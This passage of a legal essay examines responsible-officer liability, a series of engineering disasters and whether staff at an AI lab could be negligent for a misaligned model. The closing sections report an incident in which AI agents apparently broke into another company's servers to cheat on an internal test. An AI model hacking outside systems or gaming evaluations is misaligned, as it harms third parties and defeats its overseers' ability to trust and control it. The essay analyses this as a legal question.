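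The Justice Department has since closed the branch that handled these food, drug and product cases. FDLI's *2025 Significant Settlements* dates the closure to 30 September 2025. The branch's criminal work went to the department's Fraud Section, which describes its focus as the most serious white-collar offenders. A team that specialises in fraud seems less likely to charge an executive who merely failed to notice a problem, though it is too early to tell.

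### The case against the rule, and the replies

In *No Walk in the Park* (2022), Jeffrey Wasserstein and JP Ellison, lawyers at a firm that specialises in FDA law, oppose wider use of the rule. They accept that it makes sense to punish a company that lacks the staff and procedures to keep its products safe. But they think it is quite different to prosecute people who neither took part in the wrongdoing nor knew about it, since a crime normally requires a guilty mind. The Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian think tank, argued in support of the DeCosters that if the rule can lead to prison, every executive could reasonably fear imprisonment for acts outside their control.

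Park's lawyer made a more practical objection, that nobody can run hundreds of shops without delegating to people they trust. A president who checks everything personally is doing the job badly, and it seems odd to convict a president for delegating well.

The Supreme Court answered that officers may rely on delegation until they have reason to think it isn't working. This reply is persuasive for Park, because he had learned from the Philadelphia letter, which was addressed to him, that his system had failed, and largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in Baltimore. It would be weaker for a leader whose staff saw warning signs but didn't pass them on, as may have happened at OpenAI in June 2026. That leader could be at fault only for the company's poor arrangements for passing on warnings, which the Court's duty to set up preventive measures could cover.

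The rule's defenders also point out that people choose these jobs and profit from them. Daval and colleagues argue that executives are better placed than patients to bear the risk, and that fining only companies doesn't deter enough because illegal marketing usually earns far more than the fines. They also doubt that the threat of prosecution under the rule deters much, since drug companies still break the law so often. This suggests the rule has failed as prosecutors now use it, but it doesn't show that more prosecutions would work, and nobody has tried them on a large scale in recent decades.

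Wasserstein and Ellison mention a feature of the law that makes the responsible-officer rule look fairer, perhaps against their intention. Anyone who personally violates the Act, whatever their rank, can be convicted of the misdemeanor without a guilty mind. Without the rule, a packer who innocently put the wrong label on a bottle could be convicted while the president who had never paid for a second check went free.

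The argument that the penalties are small has weakened. Dotterweich paid $1,500 and served 60 days' probation, and Park paid $250. The Purdue executives lost millions of dollars, and the DeCosters went to prison. An article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, argued that courts accept convictions without a guilty mind only because the sanctions are mild, and that a ban that may last the rest of a career is not mild. The appeals court in the Purdue case had held that such a ban is not a criminal punishment, and that the government may refuse to deal with officers who could have prevented a fraud and did not. The ruling answers the legal question better than the moral one, since the ban followed directly from the conviction.

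A reasonable compromise would be to keep the rule for fines but require proof of negligence before an officer can be imprisoned. Gruender's opinion comes close, but he would require negligence for any conviction of an officer for a subordinate's violation.

### Laws that require the manager's own carelessness

Other laws on dangerous work do not punish people for their position alone. Edward Hanousek supervised a rock-quarrying project for an Alaskan railway, beside a heating oil pipeline. Workers had protected the pipeline only where they loaded the rock. One evening, when Hanousek was off duty, a contractor's employee broke an unprotected section several hundred feet away while clearing fallen rocks with a digger. Thousands of gallons of oil spilled, and some reached the Skagway River.

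A jury convicted Hanousek under the Clean Water Act of negligently discharging oil, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. He argued on appeal that criminal punishment required something worse than ordinary negligence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that ordinary negligence was enough. The Tenth Circuit agreed in 2005, ruling that the Act covers any ordinary negligence that causes a discharge, even if the person did not know where the pipe led.

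This case is worrying for middle managers because Hanousek was not running the company. The jury had to find that he himself had been careless, so he was not held responsible for the digger driver's mistake. But his failure to protect the pipe became a crime only because the driver struck it.

The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also explicitly make responsible corporate officers liable, so prosecutors can charge senior managers. Daval and colleagues count only three federal statutes, including the food and drug law, that expose officers to this kind of liability.

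In Britain, section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes a director or manager guilty of the company's safety offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or was attributable to their neglect. Consent and connivance require some awareness of what was going on, but neglect does not. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2007 that, for neglect, it is enough that the circumstances should have led the officer to ask questions. This resembles the US Supreme Court's reasoning against Park, except that British prosecutors must prove the neglect.

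British courts have also limited who counts as a manager. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Francis Boal, an assistant general manager at Foyles bookshop in London, for fire safety offences under a law with similar wording. Boal had been in charge while the general manager was on holiday, and the company had never trained him in fire safety. The court held that the law applied to people with real power over company policy, not someone who ran the shop from day to day.

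Under section 130 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences, a business owner commits an offence by deliberately or carelessly failing to supervise the business, if an employee then breaks a duty that falls on it. Directors are liable in the owner's place. Prosecutors must show that proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much harder, but they need not show that the director knew of it. The offence is administrative, so it leads to a fine and not a criminal conviction.

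Most of Australia has created a special offence for deaths at work. Victoria's version, called workplace manslaughter, covers an officer whose negligence caused a death, if the officer fell very far short of reasonable care and the risk of death or serious harm was high. This standard is close to gross negligence, and the negligence must be the officer's own. The first individual convicted under Queensland's version, in 2022, owned a small repair business and was operating a forklift when a generator fell from it and killed a friend. The offence is much easier to prove against someone who was at the scene than against the head of a large company.

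| Law | What prosecutors must prove about the officer | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| US food and drug law | Power to prevent or correct the violation, and perhaps negligence | One year in prison |
| US Clean Water Act (negligent discharge) | Ordinary negligence | One year in prison |
| Germany, section 130 | Deliberate or careless failure to supervise | A fine of €1 million |
| UK, section 37 | Consent, connivance or neglect | Two years in prison |
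| Victoria, workplace manslaughter | A very serious failure of care that caused a death | 25 years in prison |

The offence with the heaviest sentence requires the most fault. The American food and drug rule requires the least, but the German offence carries a lighter punishment, with no prison term.

### Two medical disasters without a guilty person

Where no special offence covers the harm, prosecutors must prove each defendant's fault in the usual way. The West German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957 until late 1961. Thousands of children were born with severely malformed limbs because their mothers took it during pregnancy. West Germany had no system for approving drugs before sale, so prosecutors could not charge anyone with selling an unapproved drug. They instead charged nine of the company's managers and scientists with offences including negligent homicide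 and bodily injury.

The trial opened in May 1968 in Alsdorf, near Aachen, and lasted more than two and a half years. Experts argued at length over whether the drug had caused the malformations, and the court also heard evidence about what each defendant could have foreseen. In April 1970 the company agreed to pay 100 million marks to the affected children. That December, with the prosecutors' agreement, the court ended the trial without convicting or acquitting the remaining defendants, on the grounds that any guilt was minor and the public no longer had an interest in a verdict. The families received money, partly in return for giving up further claims, but no judgment established who had been at fault.

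In the other case, polio vaccine that Cutter Laboratories of California supplied in April 1955 contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The safety tests the US government then required could miss small amounts of live virus. Two families sued, and in 1958 a jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but awarded the families $147,300 because the company had broken an implied promise that the vaccine was fit for use. An appeals court upheld the award in 1960.

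The families in the Cutter case won compensation without having to identify a culprit, but a verdict like theirs cannot support a criminal conviction. It also does not show that everyone at the company acted well. The jury considered whether the company had been careless, based on the evidence two families could gather, and no individual scientist stood trial.

### No AI offence for the rule to attach to

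The responsible-officer rule applies only to existing crimes. Dotterweich and Park were guilty because Congress had already made it an offence, with no guilty mind required, to ship faulty drugs or keep food in filthy conditions. A leader of an AI company can be punished under the rule only if the company has broken a law of that type.

The best-known AI laws do not punish officers for what their subordinates did. The European Union's AI Act provides for large administrative fines, mainly on the companies that develop or use AI systems, and creates no crime for their managers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows the state's Attorney General to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Italy has gone further. In 2025 its parliament authorised the government to create crimes of failing to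 adopt safety measures for AI systems, where the failure endangers lives or national security. Parliament specified that these crimes could be intentional or negligent, so an officer would still need to be at fault.

Older laws cover some AI products. The food and drug law covers medical software, so the maker of the drug pumps could face prosecution. That law doesn't apply to a general-purpose model that breaks into another company's servers, because the model is not a food, drug or medical device. The main American computer-crime law requires someone to gain access intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. On the published facts, prosecutors have no obvious offence on which to base a responsible-officer charge over the July attack.

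A legislature could create a crime that holds an AI lab's officers responsible for what subordinates did, but it would have to decide what counts as a violation. Jurors can recognise droppings in a food warehouse as a violation. If the offence were releasing an unsafe model, they would first have to decide how safe a model should be, and an officer could hardly know in advance what to prevent. A narrower duty would work better. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and a jury could easily tell whether a company had missed that deadline. At present, a company that misses it may have to pay a civil penalty, but its officers face no criminal charge.

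## Who was found at fault after engineering disasters?

When a building, car, aircraft or dam kills people, the American food and drug law does not apply, and prosecutors and licensing boards usually have to prove what a particular person did wrong. They often fail. Of eleven well-known disasters between 1981 and 2019, which killed nearly a thousand people in total, only the collapse of the Morandi bridge in Italy has led a court to convict individuals of causing the deaths after a contested trial. Those defendants can still appeal.

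### The engineer's seal

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell onto a crowd in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. One walkway had hung directly below the other. The original design suspended both from the roof on the same long steel rods, so each walkway's connections carried only that walkway's weight. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this difficult to build and proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, which now had to carry both walkways.

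According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, approved the change and assured the architect that it was safe without doing the necessary calculations. When a technician asked about it, Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". Neither Duncan nor his boss, Jack Gillum, checked the connection on the fabricator's drawings. Even the original connection had only 60% of the strength the city's building code required, and the one Havens built had 31%.

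The two engineers had another chance to find the mistake. During construction, part of the lobby's roof collapsed because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid their firm extra to check the whole design of the lobby. Gillum promised to personally check every connection in the hotel. The firm then reported that the walkways were satisfactory, although it had checked only the roof steel.

No criminal prosecution followed, but Missouri's licensing board took the two engineers and their firm before a state commission. The commission heard evidence for 27 days and found gross negligence, which it defined as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked all three licences, and the appeals court upheld its decision.

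Gillum's case depended on his seal, the personal stamp a licensed engineer puts on drawings. Under Missouri law, the seal made him responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents, which he had not done. He argued that he could not answer for drawings by Havens's staff because he had no authority over them. The engineers also argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The court replied that custom cannot override a statute and that Gillum could not delegate his duty, so he was answerable for Duncan's failures as well as his own.

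The court also allowed the commission to add faults together, which English judges had refused to do in manslaughter cases. It accepted that any one lapse might have been harmless on its own, but judged the engineers' conduct as a whole. This is easier to justify than combining different people's lapses, because the same people had several chances to notice what they were doing.

The board also did not need to prove that a particular lapse had brought the walkways down. It could discipline the engineers for approving the defective design, whether or not anybody was hurt. This made the case much easier to win than a manslaughter trial, but the board could only take away their licences.

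### Eleven years of meetings

Nobody at General Motors was in Gillum's position for the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The switch turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee could stall the engine, as happened on GM's test track in 2004. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that for 11 years nobody inside the company saw this as a safety problem. Engineers regarded a stall as a nuisance, since the driver could still steer and brake with some effort. They overlooked that the same turn of the key also cut off power to the airbags.

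GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths. A compensation fund that it set up later accepted 124 death claims.

A better switch would have cost about 90 cents a car, according to a 2005 estimate, or roughly $2.3 million for the 2.6 million cars that GM eventually recalled. Under Learned Hand's formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, the better switch was clearly worth its cost once anyone realized that the existing one could cut power to the airbags. But people who thought the worst outcome was an annoyed customer put the loss far too low. Whether they were negligent depends on whether they should have known how their own company's airbags got their power.

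GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. The next month, it asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long, as he told a Senate committee (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). His investigation covered more than 230 people and over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

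Valukas found that GM engineers had presented possible fixes for the faulty ignition switch to two committees in November 2004 and that nothing had come of it. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes two habits that employees had named. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes his finding that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable".

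The GM ignition switch case is an unusually pure example of the problem of many hands, but one engineer stands out. Raymond DeGiorgio approved the switch in 2002, although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. In 2006 he approved a stronger version without giving it a new part number. Investigators later could not understand why older Cobalts failed more often than newer ones, because the switches had the same part number. GM's engineers never physically compared the old and new switches, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, but an expert working for the lawyer of a family suing GM did.

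GM dismissed DeGiorgio and 14 others in June 2014 and disciplined five more. Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014) attributes the dismissals to misconduct or failure to act. Valukas found no evidence that the chief executive, Mary Barra, had known about the defect before the recall decision. GM had commissioned and paid for his report, and his law firm had worked for the company before, so critics doubted whether he had investigated senior executives thoroughly enough.

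Prosecutors charged no individual. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million over charges of hiding the defect from the safety regulator and misleading customers. The government suspended the prosecution, and a judge dismissed the charges three years later after GM kept to the agreement. Preet Bharara, the federal prosecutor in charge, pointed out that selling a car with a deadly defect was not itself a federal crime. A prosecutor would have had to prove that a particular employee deliberately concealed the defect, which is difficult when few employees understood it.

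### The two supervisors on the rig

On 20 April 2010, workers on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were preparing to seal a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and leave it for a time. They first had to test whether the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out, so they lowered the pressure inside the well and watched the gauges. If the pressure rises from zero during this test, the well is leaking. The pressure in the main pipe rose repeatedly, while a smaller pipe showed none. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the difference and treated the test as a success. The well blew out that night, killing 11 men.

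Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, BP's two most senior employees on the rig, had supervised the test. In 2012 prosecutors charged each of them with 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, 11 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of polluting water. Seaman's manslaughter requires only ordinary negligence by someone working on a ship, while involuntary manslaughter requires gross negligence.

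Raymond's *Ex-BP Supervisors Win Dismissal of Some Manslaughter Charges* reports that Judge Stanwood Duval dismissed the seaman's manslaughter counts against Kaluza and Vidrine. An appeals court agreed in 2015. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *2010 oil drilling disaster killed 11 people*, the judges read the law as covering people responsible for running, maintaining and navigating a vessel, which excluded Kaluza and Vidrine because they had been in charge of a well.

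That December prosecutors also dropped the involuntary manslaughter counts because they had concluded that they could no longer meet the legal standard. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution offence, a misdemeanor, and received ten months' probation. Kaluza went to trial on the same charge, over the same test, and a jury acquitted him, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*. Keith Jones, whose son died on the rig, told reporters that "no man will ever spend a moment behind bars for killing 11 men", according to the Observer-Reporter.

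According to PropertyCasualty360 (2015), the two supervisors were accused of ignoring several signs that the well was unstable. They had the last good chance to prevent the blowout, but people ashore had already made it more likely. BP's engineers used six centralisers, which keep a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly round it, instead of the 21 indicated by a contractor's computer model. BP also sent home a team that could have tested the cement. The company had given the crew no written procedure for interpreting the pressure test, and federal rules did not require the test. Kaluza had been on the rig for only four days, standing in for a colleague.

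A presidential commission traced most of the mistakes behind the Deepwater Horizon blowout to a failure of management. In 2014 Judge Carl Barbier, who heard the civil claims, found BP grossly negligent, partly because a series of careless acts together amounted to an extreme lapse. Nobody faced criminal charges over the decisions made ashore. Prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against BP supervisors on the rig, and the other prosecutions of BP staff concerned events after the blowout. According to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Manslaughter Charges Dropped for BP Supervisors in Oil Spill* (2015), a jury acquitted a former executive, David Rainey, of manipulating estimates of the spill's size. An engineer, Kurt Mix, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for deleting messages.

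BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion. It admitted that the negligence of its two supervisors had caused the deaths. The courts then ruled that this law didn't apply to the supervisors, and neither man was convicted of manslaughter.

### Warnings that had become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. On a call the night before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended delaying the launch. They feared that the freezing weather forecast for the launch would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. NASA officials challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then left the call to discuss it among themselves and reversed the recommendation. No prosecutor charged anyone. Thiokol accepted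 a $10 million cut in its fee without admitting legal liability.

In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the usual explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers had found damaged O-rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and recorded the decision as the rules required. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to treat a sign of danger as normal because nothing terrible followed from it before.

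Her account makes it harder to blame most of the people who took part between 1981 and 1985, since each compared the latest damage with a standard that colleagues had approved. It is a weaker excuse for the final night, when engineers described a specific danger and gave a temperature below which they did not want to launch. Negligence law can also condemn a practice that everyone shares. In a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, Hand ruled that an entire industry may be careless.

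In Japan, the question was how reliable a warning must be. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, used a 2002 government study of earthquake risk to calculate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. Sakae Muto, then a senior executive, asked outside experts to review the method instead of ordering protective work. In March 2011 a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant.

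Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. Lawyers acting as prosecutors accused Muto, Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata of negligence that caused the deaths of 44 people, mainly hospital patients who did not survive the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It reasoned that only shutting the plant down would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the 2002 study was too uncertain to require a shutdown. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025. Katsumata had died the previous October.

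Shareholders sued the executives separately, and in 2022 a different panel of judges in the same court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, about $95 billion. These judges considered the study credible and thought making the buildings watertight would probably have been enough. Hand's formula helps explain the disagreement. If the only precaution is closing a power station, a court will want strong evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence would justify installing watertight doors. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, again on the ground that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

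### Trials that found nobody guilty

Mark Forkner was the only person American prosecutors took to trial over the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, had dealt with the regulators who decided how much training airline pilots would need. In 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS worked in a much wider range of conditions than he had told them, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

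Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, with fraud, not with causing deaths. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to the plane's MCAS flight-control software and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him in less than two hours.

Boeing had already settled in 2021, agreeing to pay $2.5 billion and accepting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator. Prosecutors said the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not helped with it. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request, over the objections of many of the victims' families.

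In November 2024, a Brazilian judge acquitted everyone still on trial over the failure of the Fundão dam, including three companies. She found that the evidence had not identified whose conduct directly and decisively caused the dam to fail. The dam, which held back mining waste, burst in November 2015, killing 19 people and polluting a river all the way to the Atlantic. It belonged to Samarco, a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP, and all three companies were defendants. Prosecutors at first charged more than 20 people, most of them with homicide, but other judges removed the homicide charges, leaving environmental and other charges for the trial judge to decide. Prosecutors appealed the acquittals.

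A year later, the High Court in London held BHP liable for the same collapse in a compensation claim under Brazilian law. The victims did not have to identify a guilty individual.

The Love Parade trial in Germany ended without a verdict. Twenty-one people died in July 2010 when crowds going in and out of a music festival in Duisburg met on one ramp. Prosecutors charged six city officials and four employees of the organiser. The trial opened in December 2017, and in 2019 the court dropped the case against seven of them because any individual guilt was likely to be minor. The other three wanted to clear their names, but the court ended their trial in May 2020 because the pandemic had interrupted it and the legal time limit would expire that summer. The judges thought many people had contributed to the disaster, much as in the thalidomide trial half a century earlier.

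### Companies in Paris, managers in Genoa

French courts reached opposite conclusions about Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the confused pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. Investigating judges ended the case in 2019, but an appeals court revived it against Air France and Airbus. A trial court cleared both companies in 2023, finding that they had been imprudent but that there was no certain causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

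The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed that decision on 21 May, convicting both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fining each €225,000, the maximum. Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* reports that the judges held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and thought they could have prevented the crash by acting sooner on the icing risk and on pilot training. Both companies appealed to France's highest court. Airbus (2026) objects that the ruling contradicts the prosecutors' submissions. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reports that a Paris court imposed the same maximum fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair on 28 September over a 2014 crash in the Sahel.

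No individual stood trial over flight 447. French law makes it easier to convict companies than individuals in such cases. Since 2000, someone who only indirectly helped to cause a death is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger they could not have been unaware of. An organisation can be convicted for ordinary negligence. The rule can protect an engineer who wrote a poor training manual, while the company that issued it can still be prosecuted.

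The Morandi bridge trial had almost the opposite result. A section of the motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people, after the steel inside its concrete stays had corroded. The motorway operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, and its engineering subsidiary, Spea, left the criminal case by agreeing to pay about €30 million, but 57 individuals remained on trial. On 16 July 2026 the court convicted 32 of them. Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026) reports 24 acquittals and one case that ended because the defendant had died.

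The sentences for the Morandi Bridge collapse ranged from 23 months to 12 years, according to Holmberg (2026) in *Italy*. The longest went to Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, whom prosecutors accused of postponing necessary work. A lawyer for the victims said that two of the bridge's three identical pylons had shown the same defect by 1993 and that nobody had seriously asked about the third. Autostrade's former head of maintenance received 11 years, according to Engineering News-Record's *Italian Court Convicts 32 in Morandi Bridge Collapse Case*. A former ministry official who supervised motorway operators received five years, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Former Autostrade CEO Castellucci receives 12 years in prison*.

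The convictions therefore covered three organisations and several levels of seniority. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Morandi Bridge* reports that Autostrade's current chief executive had apologised for wounds caused by "the choices of a few", a description that is hard to defend after 32 convictions.

Castellucci's lawyers say that nobody had ever reported a safety risk to the bridge and that the court looked for a culprit without establishing guilt. Il Foglio disagrees in *The sentence handed down to Castellucci is harsh* (2026). The newspaper had criticised the earlier conviction of Mauro Moretti, the former head of Italy's railways, for punishing him for the position he held. It considers this case different because managers had systematically ignored specific warnings. But it published this comment on the day of the verdict, before the court gave its written reasons. Until the court explains how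 each omission led to the collapse, the verdict is weak evidence of what an Italian judge will accept as individual fault. The defendants can also appeal at least twice.

### The person in the driver's seat

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She had repeatedly looked down while her phone streamed a television show. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, so she had a clear personal duty and failed to perform it. In 2020 prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

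The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it started predicting her path afresh. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside marked crossings. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The agency criticised Uber for doing too little to keep drivers from losing concentration. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company.

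The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. People assume the operator had control, although the designers gave most of it to the machine and returned it to the operator only when something went wrong.

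Vasquez fits this description because a more attentive driver might have saved Herzberg, and of the people who made the crash more likely, only Vasquez was charged. The term does not imply that she was innocent, since an operator can be careless and still take far more than their share of the blame.

One of Elish's main examples was Air France 447. Much of the early discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude. The 2026 judgment held the two companies entirely responsible. If it survives the appeal, it will be a rare case of a court reversing the effect she described.

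### The eleven cases together

| Disaster | Deaths | Who faced proceedings | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt walkways, 1981 | 114 | Two engineers and their firm, before a licensing board | All three lost their licences | Conscious indifference to a duty they could not delegate |
| Challenger, 1986 | 7 | Nobody | No trial | None |
| GM ignition switch, recall in 2014 | 13 by GM's first count, later 124 | GM | Forfeited $900 million; charges later dismissed | GM had kept to its agreement with prosecutors |
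| Air France 447, 2009 | 228 | Air France and Airbus | Acquitted in 2023, convicted in 2026, appeals pending | Failure to act on known risks |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | BP; two rig supervisors over the blowout | BP guilty of manslaughter; one supervisor guilty of a misdemeanor, the other acquitted | The seaman's law did not cover the supervisors, and prosecutors could not prove gross negligence |
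| Love Parade, 2010 | 21 | Ten officials and organisers | Trial ended without a verdict | Guilt probably minor, and time running out |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 44 in the indictment | Three executives; four in the shareholders' case | Acquitted; damages award overturned in 2025 | They could not have foreseen so large a tsunami |
| Samarco dam, 2015 | 19 | Over 20 people, and the companies | Remaining defendants acquitted in 2024, appeal pending | No proof of whose conduct caused the failure |
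| Uber test car, 2018 | 1 | The safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment | She admitted the offence |
| Morandi bridge, 2018 | 43 | 57 managers, engineers and officials | 32 convicted in 2026, appeals possible | Negligence; written reasons to follow the verdict |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Boeing; one technical pilot | Boeing settled; the pilot was acquitted | The jury gave no reasons |

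### What led to a finding of fault

People close to an accident are more likely to be charged, but being close has rarely been enough to convict them at trial. Kaluza, Vidrine, Forkner and Vasquez all did something visible near the end of a long chain of decisions. Kaluza and Forkner went to trial and were acquitted, while Vidrine and Vasquez made deals and were convicted of minor offences. Vidrine's plea and Kaluza's acquittal concerned the same test on the same rig, so a guilty plea is poor evidence that a jury would have found fault. BP and Boeing settled their own cases with admissions about what their junior employees had done, and the courts then mostly cleared those employees. A company that wants to end a prosecution quickly has a reason to describe its wrongdoing as the conduct of junior staff.

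Specific warnings seem to matter more, at least when the person who received them could easily have acted on them. The Genoa prosecutors and the Paris judges both relied heavily on ignored warnings. But Thiokol's managers heard a precise warning from their own engineers and were not charged, and the Fukushima executives had a written estimate that turned out to be nearly right. The Japanese criminal courts asked whether the estimate was reliable enough in 2008 to justify closing the plant, and they were right to ignore how accurate it later proved.

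The firmest finding against individuals came in the case of Gillum, who had both a defined personal duty and real control. He could have refused to seal the drawings, ordered a check or disclaimed the parts he had not supervised. At GM, committees shared the decision, and an expensive investigation found hardly anyone in that position. Vasquez is an exception, because her duty was as clear as Gillum's but she could not change the software, the braking or the size of the crew. A written duty can therefore identify the right person or make someone a crumple zone, depending on what power comes with it.

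The Fukushima executives are the other awkward case because they had the duty, the warning and the power to act, but still won in court. The Morandi defendants may yet win too.

These cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. Disasters become famous partly because they are large, and large disasters tend to involve many people. When one person both made the decision and carried it out, as in the forklift death in Queensland, the court has a much easier task and the case attracts little attention. The record therefore supports a claim about harm that many people contributed to, but provides little evidence about accidents that one engineer caused alone.

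## Could someone at an AI lab be negligent for misalignment?

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an employee of an AI company was negligent because a model was misaligned. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, the company would have been automatically liable. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* reports law professor Gabriel Weil's point that this automatic liability doesn't apply when a model does the same thing, because models are neither people nor employees. A victim therefore has to show that humans were careless, either in how the company arranged its work or in what one employee did.

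A negligence claim against an individual employee requires a duty of care, a breach, a causal link and a harm that courts recognise. The published record of the July 2026 attack is relevant to all four, but nobody outside OpenAI knows enough to judge whether any individual was negligent.

### Duty to a stranger

People owe reasonable care to everyone their activities, including their work, foreseeably put at risk. But under American agency law, an employee who breaks a duty to their employer is liable to an outsider only if the same conduct also breaks a duty to the outsider. For example, an engineer who ignores an instruction to label files lets down only the company, while one who ignores an instruction to isolate a hacking test also endangers other companies.

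The law is slower to require people to prevent harm than to avoid causing it. A passer-by, for example, need not rescue a stranger (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). People usually have no duty to stop somebody else from doing harm either, unless they made the danger worse or had custody of that person. Whoever launched the July test runs created a risk, so they clearly owed a duty. An employee on another team who happened to see the agents' message board in May looks more like the passer-by. On-call responders are closer to lifeguards, because they have taken on a protective task. American courts can hold someone who does so liable to outsiders if doing the task carelessly increases the danger or leads others to be less careful.

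Managers can owe a personal duty too. In 1986 the California Supreme Court let a woman sue the directors of her housing association individually after an intruder attacked her at home. The directors had made her disconnect her extra outdoor lights during a wave of burglaries. The court held that directors are personally liable if they knew or should have known of a specific hazard under their control and carelessly did nothing, when a prudent person who knew the same facts would have acted differently.

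That case concerned physical injury. California judges have been much less willing to make company officers pay personally for a stranger's financial losses, which could defeat many claims against individuals over the attack on Hugging Face. This is not certain, because Choi notes that data breaches have become an exception to the general rule against suing for purely financial loss. The other elements of negligence matter most if a similar accident injures somebody or destroys property.

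### Ordinary workers or professionals

Courts could hold the people who build AI to the ordinary standard of reasonable care, as they do most employees. Choi explains that this standard depends on the job. A court might expect someone who trains models to know what a person with a doctorate in machine learning would know, but expect someone who cleans training data to know only what a school or college graduate would. Not knowing a common technique doesn't excuse someone, nor does following the custom of a careless industry. But nobody has to apply the latest research before it is well established in practice.

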